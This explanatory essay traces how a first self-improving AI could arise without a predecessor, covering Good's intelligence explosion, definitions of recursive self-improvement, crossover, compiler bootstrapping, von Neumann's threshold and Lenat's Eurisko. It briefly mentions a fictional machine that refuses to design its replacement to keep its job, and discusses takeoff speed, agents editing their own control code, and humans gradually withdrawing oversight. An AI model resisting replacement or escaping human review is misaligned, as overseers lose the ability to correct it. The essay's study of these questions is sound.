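# How the first self-improving machine could arise without an earlier one, and what its origin means for the speed and control of AI takeoff

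## What is a self-improving machine, and what would make one the first?

A self-improving machine is one whose own work makes it, or a successor it builds, more capable. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have written about such machines since the 1950s, usually picturing a chain in which each machine designs a better one. This doesn't explain how the first machine in the chain arose, since it had no predecessor to design it.

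### The argument of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the chain its standard form. His argument has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better still.
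4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument starts from a machine that already exists and doesn't address where that machine came from. The same is true of an earlier version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), which starts "once a machine is designed that is good enough". Although the argument doesn't rely on it, Good had a view about the machine's origin. He expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and teach it rather as they teach a child, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

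In the restatement by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, the human origin of the first machine does some work. Suppose people design a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than any person. Being more intelligent, M1 is also the better designer, so the best machine it can design beats the best machine people can design. M1 is itself something people designed, so it can be no better than the best they can do. It follows that M1 can design a machine more intelligent than itself. Writing best(X) for the most intelligent machine that X can design:

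best(M1) > best(people) ≥ M1

If M1 then builds such a machine, M2, the same reasoning gives best(M2) > best(M1) ≥ M2, and so on up the chain.

The inequality implies that each machine can surpass its maker, but not by how much. If each gain were half the previous one, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never reach twice the first. The inequality also depends on the assumption that more intelligent machines are better at designing machines. Good's definition guarantees this at the first step, because an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design. For later steps, the assumption needs a separate argument.

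An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that machines bring about by improving machines. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, whatever drives it and however long it lasts. If human researchers did all the work, there would be a takeoff without an intelligence explosion. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book.

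Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without getting more intelligent. Either could happen without the other. If human-level machines took over processor design, and each doubling of their speed required the work they could do in two years at their original speed, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The infinite series of doublings would fit within four years, though physical limits would stop it well before that.

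### When does improvement count as recursive?

Self-improvement covers both of the ways Good described for getting a better machine. A machine can design a new one, or it can improve itself. Good raised the second possibility while discussing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. He pointed out that such a machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

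Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which self-improvement also raises the ability to make further improvements. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), describes a system that "gets better at getting better". His example of something that falls short is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The program improves itself, but not recursively, because each new version applies the same optimizations faster and soon there is nothing left for them to improve.

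Writers in 2026 use the term in several ways. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any process in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised system from then on, including for further improvement. The revised system doesn't have to be better at making improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue along a sequence of systems. This is close to the older meaning that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which requires a system's ability to improve to grow along with its performance on tasks.

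The AI companies add a different condition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor "fully autonomously", and says "we are not there yet." But OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The two companies may differ over the term rather than the facts. A system can get better at improving AI while people still do half the work, and a loop that runs without people can stop improving. It is clearer to keep "recursive" for the growth in ability and to treat the amount of human work separately.

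### Four cases

A program that learns chess by self-play improves itself, because training on its own games shifts it towards the moves that won. One could argue that it does so recursively, since a stronger player gives itself stronger opposition in the next round. But the programmers wrote the procedure that turns games into better play, and playing more games doesn't change it. What the program learns about chess doesn't help it write a better learning algorithm. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator and converges, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. The chess program's self-improvement is bounded, since the rules of chess fix what counts as better.

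A program can edit its own code without improving itself. Some computer viruses rewrite their code to escape detection, which Yampolskiy classes as self-modification without improvement. A coding agent is a language model running inside a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it, and it can change that harness. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) discusses an agent that revises its own control code. Its criterion for recursive self-improvement is how those revisions affect the agent's later updates, so a higher benchmark score is not enough. One could test this by giving the old and new versions the same budget to produce the next improvement. If the new version finds a bigger one, or finds it sooner, the edit was recursive. A coding agent has a fair chance of passing because it changes itself by writing code, which is also its job. The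 chance is much lower for an agent that edits itself to get better at booking flights.

A model can help train its successor without changing itself. It writes training code or prepares data, and the result is a different, more capable model. This can still be called *self*-improvement, because, as Yampolskiy noticed, even a program that rewrites itself eventually keeps little of its original source code, so the "self" can hardly be the code. It is harder to say how much the model helped. If the engineers would have trained the same successor one week later without it, the model saved them a week. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count AI that selects or creates training data for the next generation as a form of recursive improvement, and think it plausible that this already happens. By the stricter definition, it is recursive only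 to the extent that the new model is also better at preparing data or at some other part of building its successor.

The boundary of the machine can also be drawn around a whole laboratory, including both people and models. The laboratory builds models that speed up the staff, who then build the next models sooner. Yampolskiy classifies mixed teams as "indirect" recursive improvement, but remarks that one can't really talk about self-improvement while the scientists themselves stay unenhanced.

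If the system is the whole laboratory, the definition does fit, but it also fits many other organisations. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching, they save 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This effect is recursive but far too small to matter. We therefore learn little from calling a laboratory self-improving until we know how much of the work its machines do and how much that work speeds up further improvement.

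### What "made by" can mean

The question "What made the first self-improving machine?" could mean who built it, who or what raised it to the level at which it could improve itself, or who or what drove its growth from then on.

Building a machine and raising it can be separate jobs. In a 1950 passage quoted by Yampolskiy, Alan Turing proposed to program a child's mind instead of an adult's. He hoped that the child's mind would contain little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and he guessed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. On that plan, most of the labour goes into the raising. Good divided the work in a similar way. Human engineers would find the right design and parameters for an artificial neural network by successive approximation, and a human instructor would train it through positive and negative reinforcement. The machine would take over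 the designing only once it was ultraintelligent.

The jobs could be spread more widely than that. One company might train and release a model, and a second might train it further until it can improve its own harness. The model might then continue by itself, with an engineer checking on it once a week. Either company or the model could be called the maker of this self-improving machine, because each did a different job. Machines may well drive the growth of machines later on, but that is no evidence that a machine did the building or the raising at the start, as one must have if every self-improving machine needs an earlier one to make it.

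### Three meanings of "first"

Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which a system's own work, rather than people's work on it, mainly drives its improvement. *Superintelligence 6* suggests another wording, that after crossover a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

The meaning of "mostly" depends on how the work is counted. Chen and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which research problems matter remained the bottleneck. The model was therefore doing most of the work if measured by code, but not if measured by decisions about what to study. Computer chips raise a similar difficulty. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* sorts explosions by how much of the process AI has to drive: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip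 technology and chip production. A system might be past crossover in software but still have to wait for chips from factories that people run.

With crossover defined, "the first self-improving machine" can mean at least three things.

Machines that improve themselves in some way have existed since at least 1959, when Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Good cited in 1965, was learning from games against itself. If the improvement has to be recursive, the date is more than half a century later. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015, and OpenAI's "early signs" of one are from 2026.

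The first machine past crossover would do most of the work of its own improvement, with people still contributing. When it arrives depends on how one counts the work, as the Claude figures show, and on how broad the machine's abilities are. In Bostrom's account, a system reaches human level before crossover. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* saw no reason why the first good optimiser of algorithms should also be a full AI with ambitions in the real world. If such a specialist could do most of the work on its own successors, crossover would come before human level, and so before takeoff began.

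The "first self-improving machine" could also mean the first to keep improving with no human work at all. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a future in which every Claude model builds the next "without human involvement". Anthropic says no such machine exists yet.

Crossover and independence from people must both apply only to improvement in the ability to make better AI. Otherwise the chess program would qualify even though it can't make better AI, because when left to play itself overnight it produces all of its own improvement without human help.

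Given the restriction, the order of the three is fixed, because a machine that works without people also does most of the work, and a machine that does most of the work also does some of it. The gaps between them could last decades, or there could be none if someone designed a machine that improved itself without help from the start. Whether the first machine had a predecessor of its own kind also depends on which of the three is meant. Samuel's program had no such predecessor, but a version of Claude that could build the next version alone would follow many models that had already helped with the work.

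## Must a self-improving machine have been built by an earlier one?

The precedence claim is that every self-improving machine was built by an earlier one. Good and Chalmers don't hold it, since both have people build the first machine. But the claim can seem true if each machine in the chain owes its abilities to the machine that designed it, and it is easy to assume when we ask of each machine in turn which machine designed it.

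### Why the chain can't run back forever

The precedence claim is the first of four statements that can't all be true.

1. Every self-improving machine had an earlier self-improving machine as its builder.
2. No machine builds itself or any of its own ancestors.
3. Only finitely many machines have ever existed.
4. At least one self-improving machine has existed.

Suppose A is a self-improving machine. By the precedence claim, a self-improving machine B built A, and B can't be A, because nothing builds itself. A self-improving machine C must then have built B. C can't be B, for the same reason, and it can't be A, because A would then have built its own ancestor. Every further step adds another machine, so there must be infinitely many self-improving machines, but there are only finitely many.

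The claim that no machine can build itself is about how a machine comes to exist. It doesn't rule out machines that rewrite themselves, because a machine has to exist before it can rewrite anything.

An endless series isn't always a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers. Each has a successor, so there are infinitely many, and few people find that troubling. An endless series of events is more troubling. If every event is caused by an earlier one, there have been infinitely many events, yet we have good evidence that the past is finite. Infinitely many events could still fit into two minutes if each interval were half as long as the one after it. But an endless series of machines, each built by an earlier one, couldn't fit into a finite past this way, because every machine takes some minimum time to build, and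 nobody had built a computer before the twentieth century.

This leaves a choice between giving up the precedence claim and denying that any self-improving machine has existed. In the weakest of the three senses of "first", the claim is false, because Arthur Samuel wrote his checkers program himself and it improved. In the most demanding sense, a machine that keeps improving with no human work, there may be no example yet. If such a machine ever exists, at least one machine of that kind will not have been built by an earlier one. So if self-improving machines are possible at all, one without a predecessor of its own kind is possible too.

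Aristotle could consistently hold a claim of this form because he thought every species was infinitely old. As the philosopher Roy Sorensen (2003) points out in *A Brief History of the Paradox*, this meant that neither the chicken nor the egg came first. Darwin showed that species have beginnings, so some bird that wasn't a chicken must have laid the first chicken egg. Sorensen adds that the egg came first because of biology, not logic. An organism can't change species during its life, so the change has to happen between a bird and its egg. If Lamarck had been right that acquired traits are inherited, the chicken could have come first.

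A model that cannot improve itself when its engineers first run it may gain that ability through further training. The first self-improving machine might therefore start as an ordinary program and become self-improving later, no matter who or what built it.

The argument doesn't show that a self-improving machine will ever exist. It also doesn't show that the first one would appear abruptly, since its builder might have been very nearly self-improving. Several laboratories could still each start a chain of their own, and people could still use other machines to help build the first self-improving one, as long as none of those machines was already self-improving.

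### Starting without a predecessor

Programmers solved a small version of this problem decades ago. A compiler translates a program from a language that people write into instructions that a processor can execute. Programmers often write a language's compiler in that same language. Something has to translate the compiler before it can run, and the obvious tool is the compiler itself. The usual solution has four steps.

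1. Write a small, crude compiler for the language in some other language that the computer can already handle.
2. Write the full compiler in its own language.
3. Use the crude compiler to translate the full one.
4. Use the full compiler to translate its own later versions, and throw the crude one away.

In 1962 Timothy Hart and Michael Levin at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp itself. They ran it on an existing Lisp interpreter, which carries out a program directly without first translating it, and gave the compiler its own source code as input. The output was the same compiler in machine language. According to their memo, which *The First Lisp Compiler* quotes, a compiled routine ran about 40 times as fast as an interpreted one. The compiler could therefore make itself much faster by translating itself once, but a second pass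 would have produced the same output.

Each later version of the compiler needs an earlier compiler to build it, but the first did not. As a model for AI, though, the example makes the first step look too easy. The interpreter could already run any Lisp program, so the compiler added speed but no new ability. Hart and Levin could also specify exactly what a correct compiler had to do, whereas nobody can specify in advance what a machine must do to discover better AI methods. The example is a closer parallel for control, because a hidden flaw in an early compiler can pass to its successors, as a flaw in an early self-improving machine could.

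One method for making flat surfaces doesn't need even a cruder version of the product. A machinist normally checks that a surface is flat by laying it against another that is already flat. To make the first flat surface, the machinist can grind three rough metal plates against each other in pairs.

Grinding A against B wears away the high spots until the two fit. They may still not be flat, since A could be a shallow dome and B a matching bowl. The machinist then grinds C against B until C fits the bowl, which makes C a dome like A. Two domes touch only in the middle, so grinding A against C wears both of them down. Going round the three pairs again and again shrinks the error. If a, b and c are the heights of the bulges on the three plates, with a negative number for a hollow, then a perfect fit between every pair requires:

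a = −b, b = −c, c = −a

The first two equations give a = c. Together with c = −a, that makes a equal to zero, and b and c as well. (The machinist also gives the plates a quarter turn between passes, because twisted surfaces can fit each other without being flat.)

No flat object went into this process, so a maker doesn't need to have the property it gives to its product. But flatness suits the process unusually well, because any error shows up as a gap between two plates, and the job is done once all three fit in every position. By contrast, three AI models that agree may share a mistake, and there is no known point at which a machine is as good at improving AI as it can be. The process also depends on a machinist who understands the method and does all the work.

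In *Natural Theology* (1802), William Paley imagined finding a watch that makes another watch as it runs. He thought this should increase our admiration for its designer, and that tracing each watch back to an earlier one, even without end, would never explain the design. His point about explanation counts against the precedence claim even if the past is infinite, because every machine would then have a builder but we still wouldn't know where the ability to improve came from.

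But Paley's watches only make copies of themselves. The first watch already contained all the ingenuity of the latest, so its designer would have designed them all. Self-improving machines change the design, so the people who built the first might understand little of what the later ones do. Paley also thought that living things needed a designer, as watches do, but the theory of natural selection later explained their adaptations without one.

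Life poses the same puzzle. Every cell alive today came from an earlier cell, but the Earth hasn't always had cells. Most biologists think the chain began with a molecule, or a set of molecules, that could make rough copies of itself. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is a leading candidate. Some of the faulty copies happened to copy themselves better and became more common. On this account, the first replicator had neither a designer nor a predecessor of its own kind.

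Engineers have a goal and can test a design in an afternoon, while the chemistry that produced the first replicator had no goal and perhaps hundreds of millions of years. The population of molecules improved as better copiers replaced worse ones, without individual molecules improving themselves. And since nobody knows in detail how the first replicator arose, we can't infer from its origin how hard it is to make a first self-improving machine.

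### Must the maker be able to improve?

People wrote the first compilers and ground the first plates, and people can learn. This suggests a weaker claim, that the maker of a self-improving machine must be able to improve but doesn't have to be a machine. The regress argument doesn't directly refute this claim, because the chain of machines can end with people.

One might object, as Yampolskiy did about mixed teams, that the people themselves don't improve enough to qualify. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler thinks the maker is the network of people who design today's machines with the help of other machines, and this network is improving even if no individual brain is. He considers this "man-machine symbiosis" an intelligent system that already modifies itself. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and programmers have long relied on software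 to translate their code, tidy it and find errors in it.

*When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) quotes a similar argument that the software engineer Ramez Naam made in 2010. Naam's example is Intel, where teams of people use computers to design faster processors, which then go into the computers they use for the next design. Those computers can run more sophisticated simulations, and the design software can take over more of the work from the hundreds of engineers on each chip. Intel's processors therefore help it make better ones. Vinding extends the point to technology in general, since people have always used the newest tools along with older ones to build the next. He adds that even Intel is a small part of a world economy on which it entirely depends.

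On this view, the first self-improving machine would take over more and more of a process of improvement that was already under way. Tyler expects people to withdraw from the process gradually, reviewing the machines' code less and less often as they come to trust it. Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, would rather keep people involved through "co-improvement", which means building AI systems to be good at doing AI research with people. They argue that this would be faster and safer than aiming for AI that improves itself. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover cases where "humans are still doing almost all of the work".

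The weaker claim may now be trivial. If people with their tools count as a self-improving system, then such a system has made every machine that has ever existed. The claim therefore doesn't explain what making a self-improving machine takes that making a toaster doesn't.

The principle that only something able to improve can make a self-improving machine also leads to a regress if it applies to anything that improves itself. People with tools can improve, so something able to improve must have made them. Vinding traces this chain from brains to DNA and from DNA to RNA, and describes it as "tools all the way down". But life on Earth had a beginning. Either the chain ends in chemistry that couldn't improve, and the principle is false, or that chemistry also counts as self-improving, and it is hard to see what wouldn't.

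I. J. Good's account of people building the first machine doesn't depend on such a principle. It requires only that people be able to build one. A reasonable way to keep "same kind" from stretching is to ask which part of the system does the improving. Without its engineers, Intel in Naam's example would have fast computers but no new chips. The company as a whole may improve itself, but that doesn't mean it contains a self-improving machine. The first such machine would have a maker that improves itself but is a different kind of thing.

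Naam's example is better evidence about growth than about origins. He observed that Google and Intel were both growing more slowly in percentage terms as they got larger, and concluded that a feedback loop doesn't have to produce runaway growth, because other effects hold it back. His conclusion doesn't depend on the definition of "machine", but it is less clear whether it applies to AI. A faster chip shortens a simulation, but the engineers who read the results don't think any faster, so their work increasingly limits the pace. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes, described a machine that "improves the intelligence that does the improving", which could do the engineers' work too. Vinding answers that other bottlenecks, such as chip production and energy, would soon limit progress instead.

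### If the ability comes in degrees

So far we have assumed that a machine is either self-improving or not. Suppose instead that a laboratory makes a thousand versions of an AI system, each doing slightly more of the work of making the next, from none for version 1 to all of it for version 1,000. It is hard to believe that any single update made the system self-improving. But if no update did, then every self-improving version had a self-improving version before it, as the precedence claim requires.

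In *Freedom Evolves*, quoted by Malcolm Pollack, the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses an argument of this form to show that something must be wrong with it. If every mammal had a mammal for a mother, a single mammal would require infinitely many before it. There have only been finitely many mammals, so there could be none at all. Since mammals do exist, it can't be true that every mammal had a mammal for a mother, even though no particular birth looks like the exception. A long run of animals that are hard to classify came between the reptiles and the mammals.

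Dennett's argument is related to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. By ordinary logic, a finite series of versions that begins with ones that aren't self-improving and ends with ones that are must contain a first self-improving version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes several accounts of what such a cutoff could mean.

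Epistemicists think that a vague word has a sharp boundary which we can't locate. On their view, some version, perhaps number 412, would be the first self-improving one, but we couldn't find out which. Supervaluationists think that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and that a statement is true if it holds on all of them. Each way of making "self-improving" precise picks out a first version, so it is true that there was a first. But different ways pick out different versions, so it isn't true of any particular version that it was the first. Others think that truth comes in degrees, and that "this version is self-improving" gradually becomes truer along the series. The precedence claim isn't wholly true on any of these accounts of vagueness.

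We can also know the order of two things without being able to identify either. Sorensen holds that it is indeterminate which egg was the first chicken egg, but that whichever it was, it came before the first chicken. Similarly, we can know the order in which the first machines in the three senses of "first" arose, even if nobody can identify any of them.

The vagueness of "self-improving" could make being first less important. A laboratory could decide to call a version self-improving once it does more than half the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, we judge a line of this sort by how simple and useful it is and how well it fits existing usage, because no hidden fact makes it correct or incorrect. Pollack compares such a line to the voting age, which we set because we need a line, even though we know that some seventeen-year-olds have better political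 judgement than many of their elders. If the line for machines is like that, the first self-improving machine may barely differ from the one before it.

Two sensible ways to draw the line could also select different machines, because a system can be more advanced at writing code than at choosing research problems, as the Claude figures suggest. Vinding doubts that ability lies along a single axis.

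More evidence would settle some disagreements about borderline machines. For example, an equal-budget test would show whether version 500 finds bigger improvements than version 499. But if two engineers agree about every result and still disagree about whether version 500 is "self-improving", no experiment will settle it, and they might as well discuss the results without using the word.

A gradual change in ability can still lead to a sudden change in outcomes. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. If he was right, one small step could separate a line of machines that eventually ends from one that continues, and where to draw the boundary would no longer be a matter of choice.

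## Is there a level of ability below which self-improvement stalls?

Von Neumann's claim was about machines that build other machines. If something similar holds for self-improvement, there is a threshold of ability below which it stalls and above which it continues. A program that optimises its own code for speed is below the threshold, since it runs out of things to optimise after a few passes. Software that could do everything a good AI researcher does might be above it.

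If self-improvement requires no minimum level of ability, the first self-improving machine could start out as almost anything, even a feeble program that someone leaves running while it slowly improves. If there is a threshold, a machine below it can't cross it alone, so something else has to bring it there, such as people, another machine or a process like natural selection. People might build a machine above a low threshold by accident, but if the threshold is far above human ability, the first self-improving machine might never arrive. Yampolskiy guesses that the threshold is at about human level, but he doesn't rule out that a less intelligent machine could pass it.

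### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann presented his argument in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He began with two observations that seem obvious but conflict. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. More generally, a machine that builds another needs a full description of its product and rules for assembling it, so it seems bound to be the more complicated of the two. A line of machines would then get simpler with each generation. The second is that living things have offspring as complicated as themselves and, through evolution, have had far more complicated descendants.

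He used "complication" to mean the difficulty of what an object can do, not how intricate it looks. He admitted that the idea was vague.

He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, such as rigid bars, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join or cut. To copy itself, the machine would seem to need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on forever.

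His design avoids this by using the description in two ways. A constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives, and a copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller, C, controls when A and B act. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe the full cycle in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

1. The machine starts with a description of A + B + C.
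2. C has B make two copies of the description.
3. C has A build a new A + B + C from one of the copies.
4. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

If d(X) is the description of X, the parent is A + B + C + d(A + B + C), and so is its offspring. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because B copies it without interpreting it. The offspring is exactly as complicated as the parent, so a maker doesn't have to be more complicated than its product.

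It can also be less complicated. Suppose the machine carries an extra device, D, which its description also covers. If an accident alters the part of the description about D, the machine will build the altered D and pass the alteration on. Most accidents do harm, and those that affect A, B or C usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but occasionally one produces a better D. Machines of this kind can therefore evolve, but the improvements come from chance and selection, so the design doesn't show that a machine can work out how to build a better one.

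Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can only build simpler machines, while larger ones can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so, a process that "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate, and the number depends on what counts as a part. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made the idea more exact by assigning each entity a "generation rank". It proves that in most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring, and that there is a threshold of rank.

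A computer virus can reproduce with very little code, so programs passed the threshold for reproduction decades ago, and no intelligence explosion followed. If self-improvement has a threshold, it must concern the ability to find better designs, which von Neumann's machines leave to chance. His argument is a reason to look for such a threshold but doesn't prove that one exists.

### Can a maker design something better than itself?

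Some people have argued that no machine could ever design a better one, which would put the threshold out of reach. In a 2012 reply to Chalmers, the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord based such an argument on the theory of computation, which sorts machines into classes by the problems they can solve given unlimited time. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, but a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can. No Turing machine, however, can determine for every program whether the program will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that a machine can't create another in a higher class, so if the first human-level AI is a Turing machine, all its descendants will be too, and none of them will reach a greater kind of intelligence.

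Even if no machine can leave its class, the classes are too broad for the conclusion to follow. A mediocre chess program and the best one in the world belong to the same class, and Einstein and the average physics student presumably do too. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person without leaving its class, because its intelligence in practice depends on how much it can work out in a day or a year.

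AI might be able to catch up with people even if the human brain can do things that no classical computer can. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes Chalmers's reply to objections based on such a gap, which is that an AI needn't be a classical computer. If the brain relies on a physical process that no program can reproduce, people could build a machine that uses the same process.

Yampolskiy gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion, that no program can give itself an ability it lacks. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The original program did the rewriting, so it could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption.

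The word "can't" is ambiguous here. A program might need a century to solve a problem with its present method, but be able to write a better method in a day and then finish in an hour. In one sense the original program can solve the problem, since it could do so in 25 hours, but rewriting itself would save it almost a century. A program doesn't already have every ability it could eventually give itself, just as a baby can't do calculus merely because it could learn to later.

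He also cites a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that a self-improving program gains very little information. Mahoney measures the information in a program by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. You need only the first version and the number *n* to reproduce version *n*, so version *n* contains at most about log *n* more information than the first. For the millionth version, that is about 20 bits.

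This is correct for a program sealed off from the world, but information in this sense isn't the same as ability. A chess program that learns by self-play could develop all its skill from the rules, a learning procedure and a lot of computing time. Its final version contains hardly any more information than the first, yet plays far better. A machine doing AI research also wouldn't be sealed off, because it would run experiments and read about other people's.

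### Two programs that ran out of steam

Even if a machine can in principle surpass itself, the early attempts to build one made little progress. The best known are two programs by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford.

AM, a 1976 program, looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and produced new ones by altering that code, for example by combining two functions or substituting one for another. It used a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find promising alterations and rate the results. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so it had to explore them with the heuristics it already had.

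The obvious remedy was to let a program explore heuristics the way AM had explored mathematics. If this worked, better heuristics would help it find even better ones. Lenat tried this with his second program, Eurisko, and found it much harder than he expected.

Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that Lisp happened to suit AM because the language is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical concept often gives another worthwhile concept. Lisp is not closely related to heuristics, and small changes to the code for a heuristic almost always gave a useless one. Lenat therefore developed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing the contents of one slot then usually gave a rule that at least made sense.

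With the new language, Eurisko designed a fleet that won a 1981 tournament of a science fiction war game with over a hundred pages of rules. Nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Lenat's team entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, and Eurisko tried out designs in simulated battles. One thing it learned was that energy guns were a poor buy, because a ship with enough armour was invulnerable to them. The organisers then changed the rules in ways that removed most of the fleet's unusual advantages, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

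Eurisko did worse when it worked on itself. It could improve some of its heuristics, but not the control code that applied them and chose what to work on next. Lenat had stored this code in a form that the program could edit, hoping that it would make meaningful changes, but he reports that "this has always resulted in bugs", partly because Eurisko didn't understand programming well enough.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) remarked that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed from AM. AM and Eurisko both made progress while they had a language in which small changes often worked. Eurisko contributed to its own language by finding new kinds of slot, but Lenat did the larger job of recognising that Lisp was the obstacle and designing a replacement. We would expect this if both programs were below a threshold of ability and a person had to do the steps they couldn't. But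 these two cases don't establish that, since a longer search on faster computers might have taken the programs further.

### The bootstrap fallacy

After decades of such failures, some researchers came to see the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as a mistake, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy". The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall examined their reasons in *Self-improving AI* (2007) and disagreed.

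Hall asked whether there is some level of ability at which a learning machine can improve itself without limit. He distinguished this level from human-level AI, because people might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and it might build another of the same kind, without any of them being able to go further. He also distinguished it from speed. At the rate computers were improving, he calculated, a human-level AI would run a thousand times as fast after ten years and could read a book in a second. It would get far more done, but there might still be things it could never learn.

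The argument that unlimited self-improvement is a fallacy starts with animals. Chimpanzees learn, but they could work forever without building an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. People also seem to have a ceiling. Children learn language in well-defined phases and then level off, and nobody's intelligence has ever grown without limit. On this view, those who think a machine's intelligence could do so should explain how.

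Hall answers that a small difference in ability can't explain how much people differ from other animals. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed in 100,000 years. He suggests that our ancestors crossed a "mental watershed" and acquired a general ability to learn. If so, chimpanzees' limits are evidence of a threshold that people have already passed. But language might explain much of the difference, because a group that can pass on what it learns will accumulate knowledge even if none of its members becomes more intelligent.

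Past failures are another reason to think such a level exists. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, from which AI takes its name, listed self-improvement as one of seven topics to study. Half a century later, by Hall's account, programs that learned from experience still couldn't learn outside a fixed area, and more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. Hall replies that engineers had also never built a factory that could reproduce itself, although every living cell does. Their failures are evidence against the designs they tried but don't rule out others. He adds that evolution got past single-celled life even though the number of possible designs grows enormously as organisms become more complex, so there must be some way to keep the search manageable, even if we don't yet understand it.

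The most general reason is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations to others before seeing the evidence. Every learner needs such a bias. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 6 could continue in endless ways, and you can only guess 8 if you favour simple patterns. A strong bias speeds up learning on problems that suit it but makes the learner poor at others, as AM's reliance on Lisp illustrates. This seems to imply that any useful learner must also be limited.

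Hall accepts this for individuals but not for groups. A scientist can spend a career committed to the wrong idea, while another, such as Alfred Wegener with continental drift, sees what the rest of the field has missed. A community contains people with many different biases, so it can eventually find a bias that suits the problem.

Hall found the argument from scientific communities most convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories, become set in their ways and die, but he saw no upper limit to what science as a whole could learn. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can build many and organise them as a scientific community. That community would be past the threshold, even if the average person is slightly below it. He speculated that the threshold for an individual might be an IQ of about 140, which he took to be typical of research scientists.

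Science has kept advancing for centuries, but the number of scientists has also grown enormously, so we can't easily tell how much of the progress came from getting better at research and how much from having more researchers. A community of machines might also differ from a community of scientists, because a thousand copies of one model would share the same bias and could all get stuck in the same place.

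### Has any brain designed a greater one?

The AI researcher François Chollet also thinks that progress comes from communities, but in a 2017 essay he used this to argue against an intelligence explosion. Billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He concluded that a single brain can't do it, and that a single superhuman AI couldn't either. In his view, civilisation might create such an AI, but only through the work of many people over a long time.

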